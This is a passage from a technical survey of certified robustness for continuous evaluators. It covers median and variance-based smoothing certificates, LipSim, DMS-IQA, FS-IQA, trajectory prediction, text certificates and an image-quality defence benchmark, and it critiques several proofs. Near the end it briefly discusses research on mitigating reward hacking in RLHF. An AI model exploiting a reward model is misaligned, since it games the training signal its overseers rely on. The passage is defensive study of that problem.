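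When a score is compared with a threshold, only one end of the certified interval matters. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses median smoothing on a score that measures how many bits of a hidden watermark a decoder recovers. A detector declares an image AI-generated if the score reaches a threshold. If the lower bound for a watermarked image is above the threshold, no change up to r can remove the watermark, and if the upper bound for an unmarked image is below it, no such change can forge one. In a ranking, changes up to r can't reverse the order of two images whose certified intervals don't overlap.

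### How many samples a certificate needs

Nobody can compute the true percentiles of a neural network's noisy scores, so the defender estimates them from N samples. The true 65.5th percentile may be higher than the sample's, and the certificate must hold even then, so Chiang and colleagues choose a score further up the sorted list. The number of samples below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution however the scores are distributed, so they can calculate how far up to go for any chosen confidence. With 2,000 samples and 99.9% confidence in each bound, they would use roughly the 1,377th score instead of the 1,311th, which moves the upper bound from the 65.5th percentile of the sample to about the 69th.

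With twenty samples, the interval at 99.9% confidence is much wider than the example suggested. Its bounds have to be the lowest and highest of the twenty scores, so it grows from 58–61 to 52–73.

A large radius eventually exhausts any sample. The highest of N scores is at or above the percentile p with probability 1 − p^N. For N = 2,000 and 99.9% confidence, p can therefore be at most

$$0.001^{1/2000}\approx 0.9966,$$

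which corresponds to r = 2.7σ. Beyond that radius, even the highest observed score isn't a safe upper bound. Ten times as many samples raise the limit only to about 3.4σ. Shumitskaya and colleagues give a limit of 3.295σ for 2,000 samples, but they require only that the percentile fall short of the last score and leave no allowance for chance. At that radius, the highest score would fall below the true percentile about 37% of the time. Their own experiments use 0.5σ and 2σ, so they stay well inside the stricter limit.

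A defender could raise σ to certify a larger radius, but the evaluator would then have to score noisier images. Chiang and colleagues put a denoiser between the noise and the model. The proof still holds because everything after the noise counts as part of f. The denoiser does the same job as a purifier, but placing it after the added noise provides a guarantee that a purifier on its own lacks.

They tested the idea on object detectors, which return the coordinates of boxes around objects, and smoothed each coordinate separately. The undefended detector had an average precision (a standard measure of how well it finds objects) of 48.7%. Smoothing with r = 0.36 and σ = 0.25 lowered this to 32.0% with the denoiser and 9.5% without it. The average precision they could guarantee under attack was 4.2%. An actual attack lowered recall, the share of objects found, by 1.1%, which they took as a sign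 that the bound is loose. The attack ran for 20 steps and used five noise samples per gradient, so it may also have been weak.

The defender also has to fix σ in advance. If another network picks a noise level for each image, the attacker can try to influence that choice, and the proof no longer applies. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, deal with this in a classifier by median-smoothing the network that chooses the noise. They then certify only the smallest radius across all the noise levels an attacker could make that network choose.

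### Accepted ranges and trimmed means

*RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) starts from a range of scores the user will accept. For example, if the clean image scores 60, the user might accept 55 to 65. The scorer draws fresh noise each time, so its output is random, and the user also chooses a probability P. The certificate then gives a radius such that, for any attack within it, the output falls in the accepted range with probability at least P.

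For a single noisy score, the half-space argument gives the answer directly. If a noisy copy of the unattacked image scores in the accepted range with probability p_A, an attack of size r can lower that probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). Setting this equal to P gives

$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big).$$

With p_A = 0.95, P = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, R is about 0.09. If p_A is below P, there is nothing to certify, because the score already leaves the accepted range too often without an attack.

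Averaging n noisy scores should help, but a single extreme score can shift the mean by any amount. *RS-Reg* therefore assumes that f has known limits, which engineers can enforce by clipping. Even then, if every acceptable score is 65, the top of the acceptable range, one higher score pushes the mean out of the range.

One of the paper's remedies, the discounted certificate, covers the mean score but gives it twice the tolerance allowed for individual scores. For example, if the limit is 65 for individual scores and 70 for the mean, and no score can exceed 100, the mean stays within its limit as long as at most one score in seven is above 65, since six scores of 65 and one of 100 average exactly 70.

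*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, a follow-up by Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, removes the need for limits on f. Its method sorts the n noisy scores, discards a fraction α from each end and averages the rest. If at most αn scores fall outside the accepted range, trimming removes all of them, because they are at the ends of the sorted list. The remaining scores all lie in the range, so their mean does too.

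The chance of success is therefore at least the binomial probability of αn or fewer unacceptable scores. In an example from Rekavandi and colleagues, each of 50 samples is acceptable with probability 0.9. Trimming 15% from each end raises the probability that the result is acceptable to 0.94, and trimming 20% raises it to 0.99. With no trimming, the proof works only if all 50 scores are acceptable, which has a probability of only 0.005. The trimming fraction must be somewhat larger than the expected share of unacceptable scores, and in this example trimming helps only when the fraction is above about 0.136.

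Trimming also increases the radius. With 50 samples, α = 0.2 and P = 0.9, each noisy score needs only about a 0.855 probability of being acceptable under attack. If p_A is still 0.95, R rises from 0.09 to about 0.15.

As α approaches one half, the trimmed mean becomes the median, but the accepted-range proof gives a smaller radius for it than the percentile bounds do. In the list of twenty scores, three are below 55 and two are above 65. The accepted-range proof counts all five together, which leaves p_A = 0.75 and a radius of at most 0.17 even with unlimited samples. The percentile proof treats the two ends separately and gives a radius of 0.26 for the same range. For example, the three low scores don't help an attacker who wants to push the median above 65.

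### A guarantee about the wrong score

Zhang and Frank raise a more basic objection to both papers by Rekavandi's group. The accepted range is centred on the base evaluator's score f(x), but the deployed system reports the smoothed score. These can differ, especially for an image-quality metric, since noise makes nearly any image look worse. Suppose the base evaluator gives 60 and the smoothed one 57. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed score will stay between 55 and 65 under attack. An attacker could then raise it by eight points, from 57 to 65, without violating a guarantee that appears to limit changes to five.

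Zhang and Frank say that users can centre the range on the smoothed score in practice, but that this invalidates the proof. It looks possible to repair the proof. If the clean and attacked scores both lie within 2.5 points of 60, they differ by at most five, so the user could halve the accepted range and take a smaller radius. The user could also compute a centre from one batch of noise and estimate p_A with a fresh batch, since the argument works for any range chosen without using the samples that test it.

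### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank return to the mean and certify it around its own value. They use the variance C of the noisy scores, which shows whether the scores cluster or spread. Their proof searches for the worst function that has this variance, using the calculus of variations, but the same bound has a shorter derivation. Let w be the ratio between the probability density of the noise around the attacked image and its density around the original. The attack shifts the mean by

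$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+G)-g(x))\,(w-1)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the standard deviation of w. For Gaussian noise the variance of w is e^{r²/σ²} − 1, so the shift is at most

$$\sqrt{C\,\big(e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1\big)}.$$

Setting this equal to τ and solving for r gives their certificate:

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)}.$$

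The twenty scores have a variance of exactly 25. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 5, R is 0.25 × √(ln 2), or about 0.208.

The gradient of the smoothed score tightens this further. Variance alone doesn't show whether the scores vary in a straight line across the noise or curve sharply upwards in one direction, and the curved case is the dangerous one. If the gradient of g has length ‖∇g‖, a straight line with that slope accounts for σ²‖∇g‖² of the variance, and only the remainder can come from curvature. The largest possible shift becomes

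$$r\,\|\nabla g\|+\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1-r^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the straight part and the second is the most the curved part can add. A computer finds R by increasing r until the total reaches τ. With a gradient length of 10, R rises from 0.208 to about 0.222.

A steeper gradient can give a larger radius. In this example the gradient can't be longer than 20, because a steeper line would produce more variance than the scores have. At 20 the line explains all of the variance, leaving none for curvature, and R is 0.25. At about 16.7, knowing the gradient doesn't improve on the radius obtained from the variance alone, because the worst function for that variance has this slope.

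The worst attack always points along the gradient, so the certificate needs only the gradient's length. This avoids estimating all 589,824 entries of the gradient from noisy scores, which would take far too many samples. If the score also has known limits, Zhang and Frank can exclude functions that exceed them, but must then find the worst case numerically.

The table applies each certificate to the twenty invented scores with σ = 0.25, again treating them as the whole distribution.

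| Reported score | What the certificate uses | Certified interval at r = 0.1 | Largest r for τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean and range (0 to 100) | 44.2 to 74.3 | 0.03 |
| Mean | Variance | 57.9 to 62.1 | 0.21 |
| Mean | Variance and a gradient length of 10 | 58.5 to 61.5 | 0.22 |
| Median | Percentiles | 58 to 61 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement over the first row comes from taking into account how closely the scores cluster. The median does best at the larger radius because the certificates for the mean have to allow for rare, extreme scores that could shift it a lot. The ranking could change with other scores.

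### Certifying predictions of rotation and age

Zhang and Frank tested their method on 100 images of rotated handwritten digits. A neural network predicts the angle, and the certificate has to guarantee that the smoothed prediction stays within 10°. Each method used the noise level that gave it the largest average radius. The full method, with mean, variance, gradient and limits, averaged 0.210. Trimmed smoothing averaged 0.120 and gave no radius for six images. Without the gradient, the new method averaged 0.090, less than trimmed smoothing.

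The next table gives the share of images whose prediction was within 10° of the true angle and whose certificate reached the stated radius.

| Method | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.20 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and limits | 81% | 57% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| The same with the gradient | 95% | 95% | 95% | 54% | 5% |
| Trimmed smoothing | 80% | 65% | 39% | 7% | 0% |

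The new method could use much heavier noise than trimmed smoothing. Its average radius was largest at σ = 0.75, while trimmed smoothing's was largest at σ = 0.06. At σ = 0.5 and above, trimmed smoothing certified nothing, because too few noisy predictions were within 10° of the base model's answer.

The two methods aren't compared on quite the same terms. Both ran at a "success probability" of 0.9, but for trimmed smoothing this is the probability P that the output stays in range, while for the new method it is the statistical confidence in the certificate. Zhang and Frank's main experiments also omit the percentile bounds of Chiang and colleagues, which did best at the larger radius in the invented example.

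A more serious limitation is that Zhang and Frank's certificates are only approximately proved. The binomial calculation for the median is valid at any sample size, but they have to estimate a variance and a gradient length. Their confidence intervals treat these estimates as normally distributed, which is strictly true only as the number of samples approaches infinity. They report that the approximation is very accurate from about 10,000 samples. But if a score has no upper bound, one noisy copy in 100,000 could account for most of the variance, and a sample of 10,000 would usually miss it.

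Zhang and Frank checked the certificates on the digits, for σ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, by searching for harmful changes with PGD. For 18 images, the search found none up to its limit of 5. For the other 82, the smallest harmful change it found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. Two of these images had a harmful change inside the certified radius, in one case at only 39% of it, so their certificates were false. They attribute this to sampling error and note that 95% confidence allows for five failures in a hundred. But PGD can miss harmful changes, so more than two certificates may be false, and the actual radii for the 82 images may average less than 3.4 times the certified ones.

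The second test used a ready-made model that estimates age from photographs of faces, with a tolerance of six years. The full method's average radius was 2.15, against 0.82 for trimmed smoothing, which gave no radius for 59 of the 100 images. These radii are hard to interpret without the corresponding accuracy. Both methods used σ = 0.75 because it gave the largest average radius, but on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that much noise leaves very little of a face visible to a model that was not retrained to handle it. Choosing σ by radius alone favours a model whose answers barely depend on the photograph.

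### Stable scores can still be wrong

A certificate limits how much a score can change, but it doesn't show that the score agrees with human judgement. If an evaluator gives a blurred photograph 85 and people would give it 40, a certified interval of 83 to 87 guarantees that the score will stay wrong. Zhang and Frank therefore report separately how many predictions have a certificate and how many of those are correct. On the digits, nearly all certified predictions were correct, but the network was already good at the task, and the proof doesn't link certification to correctness.

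Smoothing can also introduce errors, because the system reports how the evaluator scores noisy copies of an image. Shumitskaya and colleagues try to calculate an upper bound on how many pairs of images this could reorder. When no score changes by more than Δ, they count only the pairs whose original scores differ by at most Δ. But two scores can move towards each other, so pairs up to 2Δ apart can also swap, and their bound is too low. In practice, plain smoothing also makes image-quality metrics considerably less accurate, which is why Shumitskaya and colleagues train a denoiser to go with it.

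The guarantee also applies only to the norm used in the proof. If no value changes by more than r/√d, where d is the number of values, the L2 norm of the whole change is at most r. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore implies an L∞ certificate of radius r/√d, which shrinks as images grow. Rekavandi and colleagues give the general formula. For the 512 × 384 colour image used earlier, √d is 768, so Shumitskaya and colleagues' larger radius of 0.36 covers an L∞ change of only about an eighth of one brightness level. An attack that moves every value by four levels, like the one in the earlier example, has an L2 norm more than thirty times the certified radius.

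The same limit excludes most sharpening and recolouring, and it has no direct equivalent for text. Engineers could add noise to a reward model's embeddings and certify a radius there, but replacing one word may move an embedding much further than that radius.

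## What do certified scores cost, and when does the certificate say less than it seems?

### Limiting the slope of the whole network

The certificate for the similarity metric LipSim takes almost no extra time to compute, but LipSim's judgments match people's less often than those of uncertified metrics do. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) started from DreamSim, which uses three large vision networks to turn each image into a list of features. DreamSim's distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. The researchers trained a new network to imitate DreamSim's features, using only layers whose output never changes by more than their input, and then tuned it on people's choices between pairs of distorted images. They also scaled every feature list to length 1.

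If an attacker moves one image by r, its feature list moves by at most r, and so does its distance from any other image. Choosing which of two candidates, a and b, is closer to a reference x allows a more precise statement. The difference between the two distances is f(x)·(f(a) − f(b)), so the choice can't change until the attacker has moved the reference by at least

$$R=\frac{|f(x)\cdot(f(a)-f(b))|}{\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2}.$$

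If the distances differ by 0.05 and the candidates' feature lists are 0.25 apart, R is 0.2. The calculation uses features the metric has already computed and needs no added noise or sampling. It covers changes to the reference, but not to the candidates.

On clean images, LipSim matched people's choices 85.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. An attack of size 0.5 lowered DreamSim's accuracy to 46.3% and LipSim's only to 82.9%. At size 2, DreamSim was almost always wrong, while LipSim was still right 72.2% of the time.

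The certificates cover much less than these results suggest. Only 62.9% of LipSim's choices were both correct and certified at r = 0.14, and 11.2% at r = 0.42. Training for larger margins raised the figure at 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 82.9%. The true share of robust choices could be anywhere between the 11.2% certified at 0.42 and the 82.9% that withstood an attack at 0.5. The proof assumes that the network might be as steep as its layers allow, but it is probably much flatter around most images.

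### A denoiser that learns from rankings

In their method DMS-IQA, Shumitskaya and colleagues apply median smoothing to existing no-reference metrics, with a small denoising network between the noise and the metric. They train the denoiser on a weighted sum of three losses:

- The pixel loss is the mean squared difference between the denoised image and the original.
- The ranking loss applies when two images come out in a different order from the one people gave them, and grows with the gap between their scores. If people prefer photograph A but the metric gives it 60 and photograph B 64, the loss depends on the four-point gap. If A scores higher, there is no loss.
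- The target loss is the squared difference between the metric's score for the denoised image and its score for the clean original.

The target loss discourages the denoiser from smoothing away compression artefacts that the metric should detect, because removing them changes the score.

The researchers tested five metrics on three collections of rated photographs, with 2,000 noisy copies per image. The table shows results for their stronger setting, with σ = 0.18 and r = 0.36. Because r is twice σ, the certified interval runs from about the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the noisy scores. The first number in each cell is the loss of rank correlation compared with the undefended metric, and the second is the interval's width as a share of the metric's range.

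| Method | KonIQ | CLIVE | SPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing alone | 0.38 / 5.3% | 0.43 / 5.5% | 0.25 / 4.9% |
| With a denoiser trained on pixels | 0.14 / 6.8% | 0.06 / 8.3% | 0.04 / 7.6% |
| DMS-IQA | 0.09 / 4.3% | 0.04 / 7.1% | 0.02 / 6.3% |

At σ = 0.12 and r = 0.06, DMS-IQA lost 0.01 to 0.06 in rank correlation, and its intervals were 1.0% to 1.6% of the range.

On CLIVE and SPAQ, median smoothing alone had the narrowest intervals and by far the worst accuracy. Heavy noise makes all photographs look similarly bad, so different photographs get similar scores, as do the noisy copies of any one photograph. A narrow interval can therefore mean that the metric no longer distinguishes between images. On a 100-point scale, even DMS-IQA's 4.3% interval for KonIQ guarantees the order of two photographs only if their scores differ by roughly 4.3 points or more.

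An attack on the undefended metrics at r = 0.36 raised their scores by 5.0% of the range on average. The same images raised DMS-IQA's scores by only 0.14%, but the attack did not take the defence into account. The certified upper bound, which is 2.1% above the clean score on average, also holds for attacks that do. The bound allows less than half the increase that the attack achieved on the undefended metrics, so the certificate is useful at this radius.

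Scoring an image took about 300 times as long as with the undefended metric, even though the denoiser has only seven layers. Larger denoisers were 10 to 100 times slower and hardly more accurate.

The denoiser also worked less well on unfamiliar images, although the certificate is still valid for them. Shumitskaya and colleagues trained it on each of three image collections separately and tested it on 500 images from a fourth, where rank correlation fell by 0.07 to 0.13. Training on all three together reduced the drop to 0.04 but made the intervals slightly wider.

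### Adding noise to features

Most of the running time goes on passing 2,000 noisy images through a large network. *FS-IQA*, from three of the same researchers, avoids this by adding the noise later:

1. Run the metric's main network, the backbone, once on the clean image.
2. Reduce its output to 512 features, each between 0 and 1.
3. Make 2,000 copies of the feature list and add Gaussian noise to each.
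4. Score every copy with a small network and report the median.

The researchers keep the backbone fixed and train the network that reduces the features and the one that scores them. The next table compares the methods on three no-reference metrics, using 512 × 384 pixel images from KonIQ. The middle columns give rank correlation with human scores.

| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Time with certificate | Time without |
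|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing alone | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| With a denoiser trained on pixels | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| DMS-IQA | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 s | 0.033 s |

Smoothing with the mean or the trimmed mean gave the same correlations as the median, so the loss of accuracy comes from the noise itself.

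The pattern was similar for full-reference metrics. At σ = 0.5, median smoothing alone had a correlation of 0.14, DMS-IQA 0.49 and FS-IQA 0.89.

FS-IQA's speed advantage nearly disappears when the user wants a certificate. The 33 milliseconds already include scoring the noisy feature lists, so almost all of the other 6.9 seconds must go on calculating how sensitive each of 512 features is to each of 589,824 pixel values, which produces about 300 million numbers.

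*FS-IQA* suggests certifying a sample of similar images and then using the fast mode. This would show how robust the metric typically is on such images, but the user would have no guarantee for a new image.

### Is FS-IQA's radius really certified?

Median smoothing gives FS-IQA a valid guarantee about changes to the features. An attacker changes pixels, however, so the method needs to convert a distance between features into a distance between images. It calculates the largest factor L by which the features stretch a tiny change to the image received, and reports the radius

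$$r=\frac{\sigma_f}{L},$$

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the feature noise. With σ_f = 0.5 and L = 10, r is 0.05. A change of that size should move the features by at most 0.5, or one standard deviation, so the interval should run from the 16th to the 84th percentile of the noisy scores.

But L is the slope at a single point, and the slope can increase as the attacker moves away from it. Suppose moving a distance u in the worst direction shifts the features by 10u + 200u². The slope at the start is 10, as before, but at u = 0.05 the features have moved by 1.0, twice the permitted amount. The valid interval would then run from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. The proof in *FS-IQA* assumes the change is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but doesn't bound the approximation error. The radius is therefore an estimate, and the score can leave the stated interval without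 contradicting the proof.

The method does not certify an image if the slope L is below 0.001, which happened for 1.5% of images. This doesn't solve the problem, because at σ_f = 0.5 a slope just above the cut-off still gives a radius of nearly 500, when the two most different images possible at this size are only 768 apart. An attacker might also look for an image where the slope is low, since the method measures the slope on the attacker's submitted image.

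A strict version would use the largest slope anywhere within the radius. Layers like LipSim's would guarantee a limit on that slope, but probably with a similar loss of accuracy. No later version of *FS-IQA* or published critique seems to address the approximation.

The comparison of correlations at equal σ has a different problem, which is that it leaves out L. At one standard deviation, pixel noise of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.5 in the image, while feature noise of 0.5 gives an estimated radius of 0.5/L, so FS-IQA protects against smaller changes whenever L is above 1.

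Training can also reduce the effect of the noise without making the metric more robust. Suppose two photographs of different quality have feature lists one unit apart, and L is 5. Noise of 0.5 then makes them hard to tell apart, and the estimated radius is 0.1. If training stretches the features so that the photographs are ten units apart, the same noise hardly matters, but L rises to 50 and the radius falls to 0.01. Limiting each feature to between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent this, because opposite corners of a 512-dimensional unit cube are about 22.6 apart. The training loss rewards accurate scores but does nothing to keep L small. Such stretching may be why FS-IQA's correlation stays at 0.91 at all three noise levels.

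*FS-IQA* reports an average gain of about 31% in rank correlation over DMS-IQA. Much of that gain comes from the highest noise level, where pixel noise does the most harm. For no-reference metrics, the gain is 6% at σ = 0.1 and 30% at σ = 0.5. A fairer test would fix the radius in pixels and compare both correlation and interval width. *FS-IQA* plots interval width against the estimated radius, but only for its own three smoothed metrics.

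Some of the accuracy may also come from retraining, because the new scoring network learned from 80% of the rated images in the same collection as the test images. Scoring the same features without noise would show how much smoothing reduces accuracy. For metrics such as LPIPS, which weren't originally fitted to these ratings, the retrained version could be more accurate than the original.

The researchers also attacked images with perturbations well beyond the estimated radius. The undefended metric's scores rose by up to 60%, while FS-IQA's fell. This is encouraging, but they seem to have computed the attack against the undefended metric, and retraining the networks could by itself make such an attack fail. An adaptive attack, computed against FS-IQA itself, would be a better test.

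### Using fewer samples

Certifying a classifier usually takes about 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Voráček (2024), *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, reduces this number by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every sample would be invalid, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Voráček's simplest solution is to check only after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on, and to give the k-th check a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the allowed error probability. These shares add up to 1, so the overall error probability stays within the limit however long the sampling continues.

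A second version treats the samples as a betting game. For each possible value of the probability, it calculates how much a gambler would have won at odds that are fair if that value is right. Large winnings make the value implausible, so the method rules it out.

On small images, the betting version needed 531 samples on average to decide whether a classifier's answer was certifiable at r = 0.5. An earlier method, which stops only at a few preset sample sizes, needed 1,976. At r = 2, the betting version averaged 2,130 samples and the earlier method 4,623.

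The same idea should work for a score with a pass mark, because an image either passes or fails. In the earlier example of twenty noisy scores, with r = 0.4σ, an image certainly passes if at least 65.5% of its noisy copies do. If the pass mark is 50 and every copy scores above it, as all twenty did, Voráček's first method would reach 99.9% confidence at its check after 32 samples, compared with the 2,000 that image-quality researchers use.

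Early stopping helps much less when the user wants a narrow interval. Voráček needed about 47,000 samples to estimate a probability with an interval of width 0.02, and about 200,000 for a width of 0.01.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) saves computation for image classifiers by allowing certificates to fail for a small share of inputs, and uses a set of calibration images to limit that share. One variant needs only one pass through the network per calibration image. This weaker guarantee suits a system that receives ordinary images, but someone trying to inflate a score can choose what to submit and may find inputs where the certificate fails.

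### Smoothing predicted vehicle paths

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothing on models that predict where a vehicle will go next. The output is again continuous, and the right answer is the path the vehicle actually takes. An attacker tries to mislead the prediction by driving slightly differently from normal, while keeping the movement physically possible.

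The researchers averaged predictions over 20 copies of the vehicle's recent path, adding noise to either its positions or its control inputs, such as acceleration. For each of two models, the table gives the setting, with σ = 0.25 metres, that they found helped under attack on both L-GAP, a dataset from a driving simulator, and rounD, a dataset from German roundabouts.

| Model and dataset | Noise added to | Average error without attack, before → after | Average error under a 1-metre attack, before → after |
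|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Controls | 1.17 → 1.16 m | 2.95 → 1.43 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | Controls | 0.54 → 0.49 m | 0.75 → 0.57 m |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions | 0.47 → 0.47 m | 2.06 → 2.02 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions | 0.12 → 0.34 m | 6.34 → 2.71 m |

In three of the four cases, accuracy falls much less than it does for image-quality metrics. A little noise in a vehicle's recorded position doesn't change where it is going, whereas noise in a photograph can change its quality. The exception is Trajectron++ on roundabouts, where the clean error tripled.

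Poorly chosen noise can make a model's error larger than it would be with no defence. Under the weakest attack, Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts rose from 4.99 metres with no defence to 10.60 metres with control noise of 1 metre.

The attacks on the smoothed models were probably not the strongest possible. For ADAPT on L-GAP, increasing the attacker's limit from 0.5 to 1 metre lowered the smoothed model's error from 1.56 to 1.43 metres. Every attack allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage under the larger limit.

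Schumann and colleagues computed no certificates and left it to later work to determine whether they would be tight enough to use. Twenty samples would be too few for a useful interval at 99.9% confidence, as the example in the previous section showed, but the small input would help. A path of twelve positions has 24 coordinates, so converting an L2 radius to a limit on each coordinate shrinks it by a factor of only about 5, compared with 768 for the photographs.

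### Certificates for text

No published certificate seems to bound a reward model's score for every small edit to a response, though there may be a similar one for search rerankers. The text certificates published in 2025 mostly cover labels rather than scores. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a text classifier, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the category of a model's answer, such as harmful or harmless.

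Gaussian noise doesn't suit text very well. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive changes, where the attacker adds a small number to each value of a fixed-size input. Engineers can treat a text's embeddings as such an input, but inserting a word at the beginning shifts every later word by one place. Most positions then hold a different word, so the total change is very large even though the text reads almost the same. A paraphrase may change the words, their order and the length at once.

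Researchers therefore use noise made of words. *CluCERT* hides random words and replaces them with others of similar meaning. The simplest case, in which the words stay hidden, shows how a certificate for a continuous score could work. Hide each word with probability m, score many such copies and report the median. If the attacker has replaced k words, all of them are hidden with probability m^k, and the scorer then receives exactly what it would have received from the original. The share of copies below any given score can therefore change by at most 1 − m^k, so the median stays between the percentiles

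$$\tfrac12-(1-m^k)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12+(1-m^k).$$

With 90% of the words hidden (m = 0.9), the median score is guaranteed to stay between the 40th and 60th percentiles after one word is replaced, and between the 3rd and 97th after six. At seven replacements the bound gives no information. If only half the words are hidden, it can't certify even one replacement. The guarantee holds for any scorer, but it doesn't cover inserted or deleted words. Hiding 90% of a 200-word response also leaves only 20 words, which is hardly enough for a reward model to score whether the answer is correct.

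The certified radii for text are small in practice too. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified a GPT-4o detector of harmful requests, using noise that replaces tokens at random. With 1,000,000 noisy samples per request, the average radius was 2.02 changed tokens. In the earlier example from Tamber and colleagues, the attacker made 113 swaps.

A much larger radius might not be desirable, because changing two or three words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* estimates this limit and finds its certificates fairly close to it. The limit may be even lower for a reward model, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, and a certificate covering every one-word change would force the right and wrong answers to have similar scores.

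The closest work on reward models certifies something else. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model itself would have to change before it reversed its judgement of a response. In the form of reinforcement learning they use, a language model writes several responses to a prompt. Training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score is again w·h, the reward head's weights times the response's features. If A is the response's score minus the group's average, and h̄ the average of the group's features, the response stays on the same side of the average for every change to w smaller than

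$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|_2}.$$

This has the same form as LipSim's radius, except that the weights change and the input stays fixed. A response that scores 0.5 above average, with features at a distance of 10 from the group's average, has a Δ of 0.5/10 = 0.05. Ono and colleagues multiply the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a chosen amount of doubt about the weights. With ε = 0.02, the response keeps 60% of its influence. If Δ is smaller than ε, the factor becomes negative and training pushes in the opposite direction.

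The formula is exact for the reward head and needs no sampling, but it doesn't cover errors in the features or edits to the response. A response that exploits the reward model can also have a large Δ if the reward model overrates it by a wide margin.

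## What happened when all three were tested on the same evaluators?

The largest comparison of the three families is the benchmark *Guardians of Image Quality*, the source of several figures in earlier sections. The preprint, which Gushchin and colleagues published in August 2024, covers 25 defences, 14 attacks and seven no-reference metrics. The version they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025 covers 30 defences and nine metrics, and adds three collections of images and a study in which people cast over 60,000 votes. Both versions include 17 purifiers and six certified methods, so the five new defences must all be forms of adversarial training. The figures below come from the preprint and may differ in the later version.

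### Three families, three different tests

The test images were 1,000 photographs from the KonIQ collection, chosen to vary in detail, colourfulness and human rating. Nine of the attacks are white-box and five are black-box, and all try to raise the score. Gushchin and colleagues ran each attack at three strengths against the undefended metrics, which produced over 215,000 attacked images for testing purifiers against attackers who don't know about the purifier.

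The researchers tested purifiers most thoroughly, using all seven metrics and the full 1,000 images, or 50 for the slow black-box attacks. Adversarial training takes so much compute that they tried it on only two metrics, Linearity and KonCept, which they picked partly because both are easy to attack. They tested the certified methods on ten images because each score requires many runs of the metric.

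The error measure also differed between purifiers and certified methods. The main results for purifiers compare the score after attack and purification with the undefended score of the original image, so the error includes any change the purifier makes to a clean image's score. The results for certified methods compare against the defended score of the clean image, so they exclude the defence's effect on clean scores.

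### Purifiers against attackers who know about them

The table shows ten of the 17 purifiers, ordered by score error under adaptive attack. DISCO is a neural network that predicts a clean value for each pixel from the features around it. Differentiable JPEG replaces JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation.

| Purifier | Clean correlation | Score error, unaware → adaptive | Correlation under attack, unaware → adaptive |
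|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 60% | 0.45 |
| Mirroring | 0.77 | 9.8% → 88.3% | 0.71 → 0.36 |
| Resizing | 0.69 | 14.1% → 81.1% | 0.60 → 0.24 |
| Random noise | 0.71 | 16.8% → 55.7% | 0.69 → 0.57 |
| DISCO | 0.69 | 8.6% → 55.3% | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| MPRNet | 0.65 | 13.1% → 54.6% | 0.56 → 0.52 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 0.70 | 29.3% → 37.2% | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.73 | 11.9% → 32.4% | 0.70 → 0.65 |
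| DiffPure | 0.57 | 17.5% → 27.6% | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Cropping | 0.71 | 16.0% → 22.2% | 0.58 → 0.44 |
| Rotation | 0.67 | 10.7% → 19.2% | 0.58 → 0.50 |

DISCO and mirroring have the lowest error of the purifiers against unaware attackers, but they are among the weaker ones once the attacker adapts. Anyone choosing a purifier from the benchmark's public leaderboard would miss this, because the alpha version put online by the Moscow State University group behind the benchmark (MSU, 2024) ranks purifiers only by results against unaware attackers.

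Mirroring an image changes neither its quality nor the difficulty of an adaptive attack, so it is a useful check on the other numbers. It raised the clean correlation by 0.02, although there is no reason to expect metrics to be more accurate on mirrored photographs. A difference of 0.02 in clean correlation therefore means little, and differential JPEG's loss of accuracy is no larger than that.

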